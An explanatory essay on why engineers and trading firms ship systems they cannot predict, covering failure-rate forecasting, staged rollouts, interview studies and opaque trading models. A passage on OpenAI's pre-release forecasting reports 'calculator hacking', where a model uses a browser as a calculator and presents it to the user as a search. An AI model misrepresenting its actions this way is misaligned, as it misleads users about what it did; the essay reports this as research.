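# Why practitioners ship systems they admit they cannot predict

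## What "cannot predict" means, and the reasons given for shipping anyway

Practitioners often release systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. Practitioners here are the people who build, test, approve or run a system, from engineers to chief executives. They have long done this with large software, where no single engineer has read all the code. It is also common in algorithmic trading, where programs place orders on financial markets without a person approving each one, and in machine learning, where a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. Machine-learning systems are often opaque as well, meaning that even their makers cannot explain why the system produced a particular output. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are opaque in this way, and the companies that build them still release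 them.

Some practitioners freely admit that they cannot predict how their systems will behave. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 18 engineers who keep machine-learning systems running, and takes its title from one of them, who works on cloud computing at a large company. The engineer made the milder claim that the team lacks "a good idea" of how a model will behave in production (live use by real customers) until it gets there. The team can still predict something, because the company puts each model through several rounds of checks before releasing it to all customers, and these would be pointless if the team learned nothing from them.

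### Four kinds of unpredictability

Practitioners may be unable to predict a system's output for a particular input, its overall failure rate, its failure modes (the distinct ways it can go wrong), or how it will interact with users, markets or other systems. Someone who says "we cannot predict it" may be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Suppose a bank's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day, and the bank knows it gets 2% of them wrong. Nobody can say in advance which ones. The best forecast for any single question is that the chatbot will get it right, which is correct 98% of the time but misses every error. If the errors are independent, though, the bank can predict roughly how many there will be each day. The expected number is 10,000 × 0.02 = 200, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. The total will fall between 172 and 228 on about 95 days in 100,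 and the bank can hire complaints staff on that basis. But if the bank changes its fees and the chatbot keeps quoting the old ones, the errors are no longer independent, and a standard deviation of 14 is far too small.

Two systems with the same failure rate can also differ in how well anyone can predict single cases. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an average success of 62.5%. One system's performance depends on how winding the road is and another's on how thick the fog is, and a simple formula with one variable predicts either of them well. For two others, any pattern would take a much more complicated formula, if there is a pattern at all. A passenger who knows the first system's formula can decline the trips on which it is likely to fail, but passengers of the last two know only the average.

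Makers of large language models can forecast one aggregate measure well, a model's loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, which is not the same as how often it fails in use. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) described how loss falls smoothly as makers add size, data and computing power in the right proportions. The paper also said that performance on a specific task is hard to predict precisely, and that single outputs are hard to predict or control.

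Forecasting an actual failure rate is harder. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried it at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations that users had held with an older model, replaced the older model's reply with one from the new model, and counted how often the new reply fell into one of 20 categories of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4 they fixed their forecasts before looking at the live figures. Across several releases the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). That is respectable, but many rates hardly moved between models, and on the main score for GPT-5.4 the forecasts did no better than assuming that no rate would change. In the 11 categories where the rate did change by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecasts beat that assumption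 8 times. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the live rate was 35.2.

Calculator hacking already had a name by then. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that an automated search through simulated conversations would have caught it before that release. A failure that nobody has yet seen or thought of is worse. The bank may know its 2% error rate exactly without knowing whether the wrong answers misstate the opening hours or send a customer's savings to a stranger. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000.

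Interaction is a different problem, because releasing a system changes what its maker is trying to forecast. Customers who find the chatbot good on mortgages start asking it about divorce settlements. A trading program that did well on last year's prices was not tested on how its own orders move prices. Williams and colleagues measured one part of this problem by comparing a new model's replies to old conversations with its replies to conversations from after its release. The effect was modest. If the simulation had been perfect in every other respect, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. But they simulated only single replies, so they could not fully capture how a user and a model change each other's behaviour over a long exchange, although in early trials longer simulations did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

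The cloud engineer was probably talking about failure modes and interaction, which are the hardest for a maker to study without real users.

### From first test to rollback

Practitioners therefore expose a system to real use gradually. Ten of the 18 engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed described releasing systems in stages. The names, number and order of the stages differ between companies, but a full sequence runs roughly as follows.

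Pre-release tests come first and include any check made before the system reaches real users or markets. Engineers usually run the model on stored examples with known answers. One company also had a sandbox where staff could pose as customers, say offensive things to the chatbot and see whether it swore back. Engineers can also replay recorded live requests. *FIRE* (2026) describes such a set-up at a very large recommendation service, where test processes crashed more than 200,000 times in 90 days without directly affecting the processes serving real users.

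In shadow mode, the new system answers copies of live requests, but users see only the old system's answers. Engineers therefore can't yet learn how people interact with the new system. They start to learn this when the company moves a small first group of users, or a small share of the money in trading, to the new system. This first group or share is called the canary. If nothing goes wrong, the company widens the share, a procedure known as gradual release.

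An A/B test splits live users between the old version and the new one and compares the results, often on a business metric. One website-building company releases a new model to everyone if a significantly larger share of users subscribe with it. This tests sales, so a system could pass with failure modes that nobody has looked for.

After full release, engineers monitor the system. They take turns on call, typically for a week or two, and open a ticket for each fault or complaint. Some companies set a minimum, such as 95% accuracy, below which they count the system as broken. If a release goes wrong, the company can roll back to the previous version, and five of the engineers kept an older or simpler model ready for that purpose. If no earlier version will do, the company can use a kill switch, a cruder tool that stops the running system at once.

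Much of this machinery runs automatically, but at each stage engineers reviewed the figures themselves and decided whether to advance the model or hold it back.

### Nine reasons for going ahead

Nine reasons recur among the people who say yes, across machine learning, trading and large software. The sentences in the right-hand column are made-up examples of how practitioners talk.

| Reason | The claim | How a practitioner might put it |
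|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | Only real use shows how the system behaves | "We've tested everything we can think of. Now we need customers on it." |
| Limited damage | Failures will be small, quick to notice and reversible | "If it breaks, it breaks for 1% of users and we switch back in five minutes." |
| Net benefit | Expected gains exceed expected harms, or delay costs more than release | "It will make mistakes, but people are worse off every month they wait for it." |
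| Good results so far | The system has performed well, so nobody needs to understand it | "It has made money for three years and I've stopped asking why." |
| Competition | Rivals will ship a similar system anyway | "If we sit on this, someone less careful has it out by spring." |
| Gradual adaptation | Society adjusts better to a series of small steps than to one large one | "Better that people meet a weak version now than a strong one out of nowhere." |
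| Unavoidable failure | Every complex system fails unpredictably, so failure is no ground for holding back | "Show me a system this size that has never gone down." |
| Disclosed risk | Users had a warning and chose to take the risk | "It says 'beta' on the front page." |
| Deadlines and revenue | Schedule, customers or investors require release now | "We promised it to the client for the first of the month." |

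Practitioners rarely give just one reason for shipping a system they cannot predict. A team that wants to learn from use will usually add that the damage is limited, since otherwise the harm might outweigh what the team learns.

### Justification and excuse

A distinction from moral philosophy helps to sort these reasons. J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) separates two ways of answering an accusation. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. In Austin's example, a person who has dropped a tea tray could justify it by saying "an emotional storm was about to break out" or excuse it by saying "there was a wasp." He allowed that some pleas are unclear. Someone who pleads provocation may mean that he lost control of himself, which is an excuse,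 or that he was entitled to hit back, which is a justification. Marcia Baron's *Excuses, Excuses* points out that philosophers still have trouble agreeing on exactly what the difference is.

In *Accounts*, the sociologists Scott and Lyman (1968) applied the distinction between excuses and justifications to everyday talk. They defined an account as a statement someone makes to explain unexpected or improper conduct. The excuses they listed include accident, lack of knowledge or free will, and blaming somebody else. The justifications include claiming that nobody was hurt, appealing to loyalty, and "condemning the condemners", which means complaining that other people do the same or worse and get away with it.

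Five of the nine reasons are justifications, at least before release. Net benefit and gradual adaptation are the clearest examples, since the practitioner claims that release is right. Limited damage is close to Scott and Lyman's claim that nobody was hurt. Good results so far and learning from use are also justifications, because a practitioner offers each as a reason to think going ahead is sensible.

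Saying that failure is unavoidable is mostly an excuse, a version of the plea of accident. Scott and Lyman observe that people accept this plea because accidents seldom happen to any one person; someone who has the same accident again and again becomes known as clumsy. The plea is slightly odd here because a practitioner who says that all complex systems fail can no longer claim that failure is rare.

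An engineer who cites deadlines and revenue is offering an excuse if a manager set the date. The chief executive who set it is offering something nearer to a justification, by appealing to what the company owes its investors. Competition and disclosed risk resemble Austin's example of provocation, in that each can serve as either a justification or an excuse. "Rivals will ship it anyway" can mean that one more release adds no harm, or that the rivals left the company no choice. Pointing to a warning label can mean that users consented and so were not wronged, or that they were responsible for whatever happened.

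Austin, Scott and Lyman were mainly thinking of people who answer for something they have already done. An excuse given in advance is odd, because the speaker admits that an act will be wrong while announcing it. We would therefore expect mostly justifications before a release and more excuses after a failure. Learning from use can easily shift from a justification, "we have to release it to find out", to an excuse, "nobody could have known". Scott and Lyman list almost exactly this excuse, in which the speaker knew that harm was possible but could not tell how likely it was. It is partly undermined if the practitioner said beforehand that the system was unpredictable, because they knew what they were missing and released it anyway.

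The size of the harm also matters. Prospect's *Everyday philosophy* retells Austin's example that inadvertence excuses treading on a snail but not on a baby. Likewise, saying an error was unforeseen may partly excuse the maker of a photo app that mislabels a dog, but it is a much weaker excuse for the maker of a program that miscalculates a drug dose.

### What interviews, statements and postmortems can reveal

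Engineers who speak anonymously can say things that no press office would allow and describe routines that nobody writes down. But their answers depend on the questions. Shankar and colleagues asked open questions about workflow, did not probe for views on risk, and spoke to no product managers. A friendly interviewer may also suggest the reason. One who opens with "you must have been under a lot of pressure" will probably hear about deadlines. *Cooperative Accounts* (Poulson, Carter and Crowley, 2017) describes a similar exchange, in which a game warden found a hunter with an untagged deer and told him pleasantly that he had to remember to tag it first thing. The hunter then explained that he hadn't thought about the tag.

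Public statements show what a company is willing to defend on a known date, but they are likely to lean towards justification. *Public accounts*, a study of letters to the editor defending sports teams' Native American symbols, reports mostly justifications, including denial of injury and assertion of benefit. Outsiders also struggle to check AI companies' claims about their models because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the laboratory that built a model often holds the most informative evidence.

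A postmortem is a written account, by the operator or an authority, of what caused a failure. A good one is based on logs, which makes it the best source for what happened and what the operator knew at each hour. But its writers already know the outcome, and an operator may write with lawyers and customers in mind. People also seldom write postmortems for releases that went well.

In all of these settings, the stated reason may not be the cause of the decision. Scott and Lyman argue that people fit their accounts to the audience and sometimes give one they do not believe, such as "family problems", because it ends the questioning. An engineer might explain the same release to a colleague as a way to learn from use, to a journalist as a net benefit, and at home as a deadline that had to be met. A company's conduct is a partial check on its stated reason. If it releases because it expects limited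 damage, it ought to keep a working rollback and hesitate where no rollback could repair the harm. If it ships just as readily without a rollback, it probably did not decide to release because it expected limited damage.

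## What machine-learning engineers say in interviews

Shankar and colleagues, who recorded the cloud engineer's remark about production, studied what tools engineers need to keep machine-learning systems running. They recruited people responsible for a model in live use, in rounds during the 2021–22 academic year. The first round drew on the professional contacts of the academics involved and leaned towards larger companies and the US West Coast. For later rounds, the researchers advertised in online communities and looked for people at smaller firms. The final 18 engineers were split evenly among companies of fewer than 100 people, companies of 100 to 1,000 and larger ones. Some worked on self-driving cars, others on advertising, banking or cybersecurity. By the sixteenth interview, the researchers were mostly hearing familiar themes.

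The interviewers asked about workflow, so reasons for releasing a system came up only when an engineer volunteered them. The interviews therefore contain few such reasons, but at least the interviewers didn't suggest them.

A cloud engineer, speaking about the time before release, said, "We don't have a good idea of how the model is going to behave." Some ignorance is normal at that stage. An engineer at a small finance company went further and had "no idea" how well the team's models, which were already running, performed on live data.

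### What engineers do instead of predicting

A staged release can take several months to bring an idea from first experiment to all of a company's users, and by then people's habits may have changed so much that the idea no longer makes sense. The cloud engineer's company accepts the delay so that it can "catch problems before they've met customers". This applies only to the internal stages, because the canary exposes some customers to the problems, though fewer than a full release would.

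Ten of the 18 engineers also add failures from live use to the examples they use to test the next model. At one small language-technology company, every failed prediction goes into a queue that three people work through once a week, and analysts then collect more examples of the same kind. A manager working on self-driving cars contrasted this with academic research, where most people test against fixed data. A test set built this way should stop the same failure from getting through twice, but it will not contain a failure mode that nobody has yet run into or thought to simulate.

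Before the first release, eight engineers' teams chose a product metric, such as the share of users who click on something or the share who leave. They then promoted a change only if that metric improved. A manager at a bank thought many machine-learning projects fail because teams show their bosses impressive accuracy curves instead of the business figures the bosses use to judge everyone else. A product metric also greatly reduces how much the team has to predict, because a trial on live users can show whether subscriptions rise even if nobody knows what the model will do in a given case.

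When a model makes mistakes, engineers often write a rule to work around them. One customer-service chatbot made up opening hours, so its engineers made the software discard any suggested reply that contained a time of day. Another team's model kept failing to recognise the name of the Egyptian president, which has many spellings, and an engineer added a simple check for similar spellings because relabelling the training data would have been far more work. The cloud company wrote fixed rules for its most important customers. When COVID began, it set resources aside for the hospitals among them instead of leaving the allocation to the model.

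The rules that engineers add to control an opaque model pile up. An engineer who works on recommender systems said it was too risky to remove old ones even after the model had improved, because nobody could be sure what else would break. The added rules can therefore make the whole system harder to understand.

### Errors that nobody notices for weeks

The argument that failures will do limited damage depends on engineers noticing them quickly. The finance engineer said that feedback on live predictions arrives at least two weeks late and sometimes never arrives. Five others also described delays.

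Suppose a payments company's model checks 1,000 transactions a day, and a new version lets frauds through. If customers take two weeks to report a fraud, the new version will have checked 14,000 transactions before the first report. Releasing it to 1% of transactions cuts this to 140, but only if the company waits two weeks before raising the percentage. The company can switch back in five minutes either way, but that won't undo the frauds it has already let through.

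Some teams pay for labels so they can find errors sooner. A small marketing firm hired freelancers to label about 20 live examples by hand every day. If the model's true error rate is 2%, they will find about two errors in a five-day week. If the rate doubles, they will find about four, and a busy team could easily attribute the increase to chance.

Engineers can also miss errors that are already detectable, because a model with a bug usually keeps producing answers. The self-driving manager recalled that someone had swapped two variables in a code change. Training accuracy stayed high, and the team found the mistake only because a colleague happened to read the code closely. The recommender engineer discovered that half the values in one model input had been missing for a "long time". Automatic alerts should help catch such problems, but the same engineer reckoned that 90% of them needed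 no immediate action and ignored most of them. At an advertising company, new engineers panic during their first two turns on call, so they first shadow a colleague until they know which alerts matter.

The argument that damage will be limited is more convincing when users complain immediately. A customer will probably complain the same afternoon if a chatbot swears at them, but a fraud model that is slightly too lenient will not prompt a complaint that quickly.

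### Agents on a short lead

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents, systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps and uses tools such as databases. Between April and November 2025 they surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams. Their main survey figures come from the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so many of these figures are based on fewer than 86 answers.

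Of the 66 respondents who gave reasons for building and deploying an agent, 80% chose higher productivity, 72% chose fewer hours of human work, and only 12% chose reducing risk. Yet only 39% of teams had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the job, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. Of those who had tried alternatives, 83% preferred the agent, and some interviewed teams said that an agent taking several minutes was still ten times faster than a person. But to judge whether an agent is a net benefit, a team must weigh the hours saved against the harm from the agent's mistakes, and without a baseline it will struggle to tell whether a person would have made fewer.

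These practitioners reported reliability as their biggest problem, yet they were using agents. Pan and colleagues call this a paradox and explain it by how little the agents are allowed to do. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for many more steps. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had also fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but cannot change the order or add a fourth task.

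Checking an agent's work early helps partly because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step wrong 2% of the time, independently, it has a 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82 probability of completing ten steps without an error, and a 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13 probability of completing 100. After ten steps, about one run in five contains an error, which a person checking at that point can correct before later steps build on it.

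The more important limits are on what the agent is allowed to do. One team's agent investigates faults in live software and writes bug reports, but it has no permission to change the software. The team cannot predict which reports will be wrong, but it knows from the permissions, without having to understand the model, that a wrong report will not itself shut down a server. An engineer might still believe a wrong report and shut down the server by hand. The team therefore relies on predicting what its staff will do instead of what the agent will do, and it knows its staff better and can train them.

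Of 31 respondents who said how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people to check the outputs, and 52% used another language model as a judge. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also had people review its verdicts. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers). With only 31 answers, the true share relying on people could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%, even if the sample were random. It was not, because the researchers found respondents at an agent conference, a meetup and an online course, and through their professional networks. They ask readers to treat the numbers as evidence of how teams approach the problem, not as fixed rates.

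These limits give the team a stronger reason than the finance engineer had to expect limited damage, because the team restricts the harm before release and does not have to notice it in time. They also make the agent less useful. A company that wants an agent to run all day without supervision has to give up the limits that made it comfortable releasing one.

### Scores that nobody knows how to act on

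In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found that many practitioners who get bad test results cannot fix the product but release it anyway. In early 2025, they interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly models supplied by other companies. Only seven were software engineers or data scientists; the rest were researchers, designers and marketing staff. Seventeen had trouble using evaluation results to improve their products, which is the gap in the title.

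The answer a user sees depends on the model, the wording of the instructions, the documents the system retrieves and several numerical settings, which all affect one another. One designer described getting a score of 4.6 out of ten and having no idea why. A young Black woman who tried another team's training chatbot found it patronising, which none of the developers had noticed. They took her reaction seriously, but could not tell from it whether to change the tone of the instructions, the length of the replies or the whole structure of the conversation.

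Twelve of the 19 practitioners start with what they call vibe checks, trying out prompts and judging whether the answers feel right. Some also fall back on such judgement when the numbers do not help. A designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same prompt for different characters, read the results aloud and recorded a mark out of ten for each in a spreadsheet. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. One team often throws everything out and starts again, which may well be quicker, but the team does not learn what was wrong.

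Some teams evaluate their systems but don't act on the results. A researcher at a company that makes case-management software asked what would happen if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of how far its answers are supported by the documents it retrieves. The best answer she got was that the team would monitor for trends. When she asked whether the company would pull the product over bad scores, nobody answered. A data scientist at another company said that when problems turn up late in development, colleagues reply, "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." In the data scientist's experience, nobody ever invests in fixing those problems.

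The decision to ship often seems to rest on something other than the evaluation. If no score would make a company delay, the score cannot be part of its reason for going ahead. Practitioners can partly defend having no cut-off, because a cut-off of 0.6 for a measure that nobody quite understands would be arbitrary and might only encourage people to choose an easier measure. The case-management team had picked groundedness partly because people objected to it least. Some of the engineers in the 2021–22 interviews could set a minimum accuracy more easily, because an image classifier is either right or wrong about a picture, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot is patronising.

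A team can set a rule for when to ship without having one perfect number. The data scientist who complained about problems going live also described a better method. The team first lists what must not happen, then derives requirements from that list and ties each test to a requirement. A failed test would give the team a reason to wait by showing which requirement the product has not met, even though it would not explain why.

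Practitioners sometimes run out of time or patience. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) report interviews with five practitioners, held in Korean, about products such as banking chatbots and summaries of call-centre conversations. One had spent two months adjusting prompts. Accuracy rose, but eventually, the practitioner said, "we just had to settle." Another said that many complaints came in once people began using the product, and that the team used them to develop the next version. Lee and Kahng compare these early releases to extended beta tests.

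Learning from use can work. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents (2026)* describes a case where users complained that an agent had missed information that was easy to find. The developers could not tell whether the agent was writing poor search queries, choosing poor sources or running into broken tools. They found the causes after they began recording each step the agent took in production, though they could have set up this recording before release.

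### Deadlines, incentives and other people's jobs

Workflow studies mention schedule pressure only in passing. Research on responsible AI, meaning work to find and reduce harms such as bias or breaches of privacy, covers it more directly. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed practitioners about how a company's culture and structure help or hinder this work. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 similar studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development.

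In the reviewed studies, the people checking for harm often have to work to the product team's timetable, which leaves time for only a superficial look. Leaders frequently resist further checks that would cost money or delay a launch. These problems are worse at start-ups, because they are trying to survive and seldom have a team dedicated to this work. This is good evidence that deadlines and revenue influence releases even when nobody gives them as a reason.

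It is weaker evidence of how often they decide the matter, because it counts papers rather than companies, and because people whose job is to raise concerns are more likely than their colleagues to remember the ones that were overruled. Deng and colleagues also found signs of improvement. Several studies from 2024 and 2025 describe leading firms that require AI tools to meet set risk thresholds before deployment, and practitioners report that the prospect of regulation helps them get time and money.

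More time would not help an engineer who thinks the checks are irrelevant. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model (2025)* describes a technology organisation where researchers sat in on governance and project meetings during 2023. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates and checklists, but found a bigger problem: staff felt no connection to the process or resisted it. The study covers only one organisation, but the researchers watched people at work as well as interviewing them.

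Engineers may also believe that the harm is real but that somebody else should deal with it. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI practitioners and found this belief throughout. One compared his work to building a pipe-making machine that somebody else buys and uses to make gun barrels. Another, who had built a machine-translation demo from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the software framework because others had written it. He placed final responsibility for the service on the client who deployed it. The technical lead at a company making virtual-reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users.

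To Widder and Nafus, the translation engineer seemed to be stating a fact about how the industry divides up its work, not making excuses. He was partly right, since someone who publishes a general-purpose component cannot foresee every use of it. But this division of labour is badly suited to systems whose parts fail in combination. If each team tests only its own component, nobody may be responsible for catching a failure that involves three of them at once.

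The problem has probably grown since those interviews. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed built their agents on closed models, which outsiders can use but not inspect, and the makers of such models do not know every product that uses them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain (2026)* still cites the finding by Widder and Nafus to describe how responsibility gets lost. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM (2026)*, based on interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology organisations, people's ideas about who is accountable depended partly on whether they saw the language model as a tool under human control or as a teammate. Seeing the model as a teammate could let people pass responsibility to it.

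### The reasons engineers leave out

Of the nine reasons for shipping, engineers most readily volunteer learning from use. The cloud engineer's remark is one example. A researcher on media filtering gave another when she told van der Maden and colleagues that she does not know what good looks like until the product is out in the world. Limited damage shows more often in what engineers do, such as releasing to colleagues first or keeping an old model ready, than in what they say. They mention deadlines and revenue mostly as complaints. They describe net benefit as productivity, but the survey asked for reasons, so those answers were not unprompted.

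Engineers expect failure but seldom offer it as an excuse. Those interviewed by Shankar and colleagues spoke of growing paranoid about hidden bugs, and concluded that they should check more carefully. Any rule that promotes a model whenever its product metric improves implicitly treats good results so far as a reason to ship, although nobody said that understanding was therefore unnecessary. The argument that users were told of the risk appears only in a loosely related form. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems (2019)* found that developers ultimately passed the main responsibility to users, even when they were committed to preventing harm. This finding concerns who answers for the system, and users can end up responsible without ever having seen a warning.

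The engineers quoted in these studies do not argue that a rival would release the same system anyway, or that society needs time to get used to it. The closest they come to the first argument is describing start-ups' fight for survival. The omission is only weak evidence that they do not believe these arguments, because the interviewers mostly asked how people build and test systems, which gave engineers little reason to mention rivals' plans. Many of those interviewed may never have decided whether to release anything, only whether a model was ready for the next stage. People who agree to talk about evaluation are also likely to care about it more than most, and van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed teams that have given it up.

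## What researchers found inside trading firms

Trading programs are either rule-based or built on machine learning. For a rule-based program, a trader studies a market and devises a strategy, which programmers turn into fixed instructions, such as to buy a share if demand for it suddenly rises and sell it a few seconds later if the price has gone up. ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge* dates the spread of such programs to the early 2000s. Since the mid-2010s, more and more firms have added or switched to machine-learning models that work out their own strategy. People still choose the data and the design, but the model determines what to buy, when and how much. The most opaque models are deep neural networks, which learn by adjusting huge numbers of internal settings until their predictions fit past data. An engineer can look up any of these settings, but they seldom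 correspond to a reason a trader would recognise, such as rising demand.

### Programs that no single employee understands

Before machine learning was common, traders were already running programs they only partly understood. In *Organizational Ignorance*, Lange (2016) studied five high-frequency trading firms, which use very fast programs to make large numbers of small trades. She watched traders at work, for up to six weeks at one firm, and drew on 82 interviews with traders, lawyers and others in the industry. The traders often answered her questions with "That I don't know", and at first she suspected them of hiding something. A lawyer who worked for such firms told her they might really not know.

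In the fastest firms, a trader comes up with a strategy and several developers each write part of the code without seeing the rest. One trader compared this to doing a jigsaw puzzle with no picture. At some firms, even the head of trading doesn't know how a program trades, only which products it trades. Firms accept this because their strategies are short and simple, and an employee could copy the code in minutes and take it to a rival. A lawyer who had once run a trading firm said that theft is hard to prove, and that by the time anyone proves it, the rival is already using the code.

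Keeping traders from seeing each other's work had benefits besides secrecy. One chief executive told Lange that it prevents them from imitating each other, so the firm's strategies stay different. Another informant said the arrangement made it easier to comply with regulations, because managers know who wrote which part and can hold that person responsible if it goes wrong. Responsibility is clearer here than in the AI supply chain, though in both the parts may fail in combination.

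The firms deal with that problem by giving control over risk and capital to a separate team, which does not need to know the strategy to do this work. The team's checks sit between the trading program and the exchange. They block orders outside set price limits, catch typing errors such as $1 instead of $1,000, and stop the program when its losses reach a set amount.

The traders' ignorance is milder than our ignorance of how a neural network works, since somebody at the firm wrote every rule and the owners could read all the pieces together. Some of it was also for show. One trader insisted on switching off the screen with his code before Lange sat down. He knew she could not read it, but he did not want colleagues to see him showing it to her. After they had gone home, he explained the whole system to her in detail and said that high-frequency trading was "not more complicated than this".

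*Structured interviews of computer-based traders* (Beunza, Millo and Pardo-Guerra, 2012), an earlier study for the British government's Foresight project, describes similar habits. The researchers approached more than 60 senior people in the industry and interviewed 14 in late 2011, so the sample is small and largely self-selected. One executive said that each of his firm's quants (mathematically trained researchers who design trading models) knew only their own models, and that only one or two people could see all of them. He called his traders "anti-traders". The programs did the trading, and the traders' job was to wind down the firm's positions when the market behaved strangely or a system failed.

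At another firm, the program did this automatically. If prices moved by 2% or 3% because of news that wasn't in the model's data, the program assigned less confidence to its forecasts and sold its holdings. "When you don't know, you stay out," the executive explained. The makers of the case-management software had no similar rule for withdrawing their product.

The executives Beunza and colleagues interviewed also thought outages were unavoidable. One said some outside system his firm depended on failed several times a month. He and others took this as a reason to agree in advance whom to call and when to stop trading, not as an excuse for failure.

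### The model that managers refused to trade

Machine learning made the problem harder, because it might leave nobody at the firm able to explain the strategy. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on 182 interviews from late 2017 to late 2020 at hedge funds, trading firms, banks, exchanges and regulators. Forty-five were with people applying machine learning to investment, trading or risk management. Hansen and Borch argue that these people use models to reduce their uncertainty about markets, but take on a new uncertainty about the models because the models are opaque. They call this "critical model uncertainty".

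How much this matters depends on what the firm does with the predictions. One bank, which settles its clients' trades and lends them money for trading, used a neural network to look for unusual trading among millions of transactions a day. A client that normally trades once a second might suddenly make 10,000 trades in a second, perhaps because its own program has gone wrong. The bank's staff then phone the client to check that everything is all right. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary phone call, and if the network misses something, the bank is usually no worse off than it was without the network, as long as staff keep looking for unusual trading themselves.

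A model that places its own orders can do more damage. A quant at a large British hedge fund told Hansen and Borch about a model that had done well in ten years of backtests, which simulate trading on past prices. The quant called it "the best we had ever done". Senior management refused to trade it because the team could not explain where its predictions came from. The quant thought this was a shame, but accepted that the fund could not trade a model without knowing why it made money.

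We cannot tell whether the managers were right, because the fund never found out what the model would have earned. But they had good reason to be suspicious of the backtests. Twelve of the 45 machine-learning users raised the problem of overfitting, in which a model treats random noise in past data as a real pattern. Suppose a team tries 1,000 worthless strategies, each with an even chance of making money in any given year. Each has a 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of making money ten years in a row. The team should expect about one strategy to have a perfect ten-year record, and it will want to show that one to management.

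The usual defence against overfitting is to hold back some of the data and test the finished model on it. An overfitted model will do well on the data it learned from and badly on the rest. The test works best the first time, because if the model fails and the team keeps adjusting it until it passes, the team has begun to fit the held-back data as well.

Markets also change. A senior director at another British fund contrasted trading with facial recognition, where the data reflect something stable. A software developer who had worked at a high-frequency firm in Chicago watched new colleagues try to rebuild machine-learning strategies that had made money elsewhere. They seldom succeeded, and the results looked random to him.

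An explanation would have given the managers something to check besides the record. If the quants had said that the model made money because large pension funds all trade on the last day of the month, the managers could have asked whether the funds still did so, and guessed what would happen if they stopped. Svetlova and Arnoldi, who conducted 22 interviews about machine learning in finance, found that such models have little basis in established financial theory. They call users' lack of knowledge about causes "causal ignorance". An explanation doesn't guarantee that a pattern is real, though, because people can also think of plausible explanations for patterns that arose by chance.

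Most of the traders and portfolio managers Hansen and Borch interviewed were uncomfortable with models they could not follow, and many were reluctant to put money on them. Man Group and BlackRock, two of the world's largest asset managers, had shelved models for being too opaque. A quant at an American hedge fund sympathised, having once priced products so complicated that it was hard to tell how they would behave in different markets. The quant expected simple statistical models to survive because people can see roughly what those models will do under stress, whereas nobody can keep track of a neural network with ten or more layers.

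Clients may be another reason for caution. A former portfolio manager who now sells analytical tools said that asset management firms in particular need to understand how a model reached its answer. These firms invest other people's money, and they would struggle to explain a large loss to a pension fund by citing only the model's past accuracy.

### Firms that trade opaque models

A smaller number of firms have committed entirely to complex machine-learning models. *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* (Borch, 2022) uses 213 interviews to compare rule-based trading with machine learning. Borch found that people lack insight into how and why some machine-learning systems produce their trading rules, and that this changes the risks a firm runs, particularly when markets change dramatically. His book *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), based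 on more than a decade of fieldwork, describes systems that are becoming more opaque even to their designers.

One reason to trade with such models is that they may find patterns people would miss, which firms hope will give them an edge over competitors. A pattern that is easy to explain is probably also easy for competitors to find, and once enough of them trade on it, the profit disappears. Opacity can therefore be an advantage. The former portfolio manager wanted a model simple enough to show its basic logic but too complex for rivals to copy easily.

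Executives in the Foresight interviews already felt pressure to find new patterns. They said that by 2011 firms could no longer make easy money just by being faster than everyone else, and one had decided to invest in the "cleverness" of his models instead. Traders do talk about competition, which the machine-learning engineers hardly mentioned, but they mean that rivals reduce their profits, not that a rival would release the same risky system anyway.

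Another argument is that human traders are opaque too. In *Robo traders not so different from us, says Man AHL risk chief*, a manager with long experience of overseeing machine-learning programs compares the work to monitoring human portfolio managers. Man AHL is part of Man Group, which has therefore both shelved an opaque model and defended trading with machine learning.

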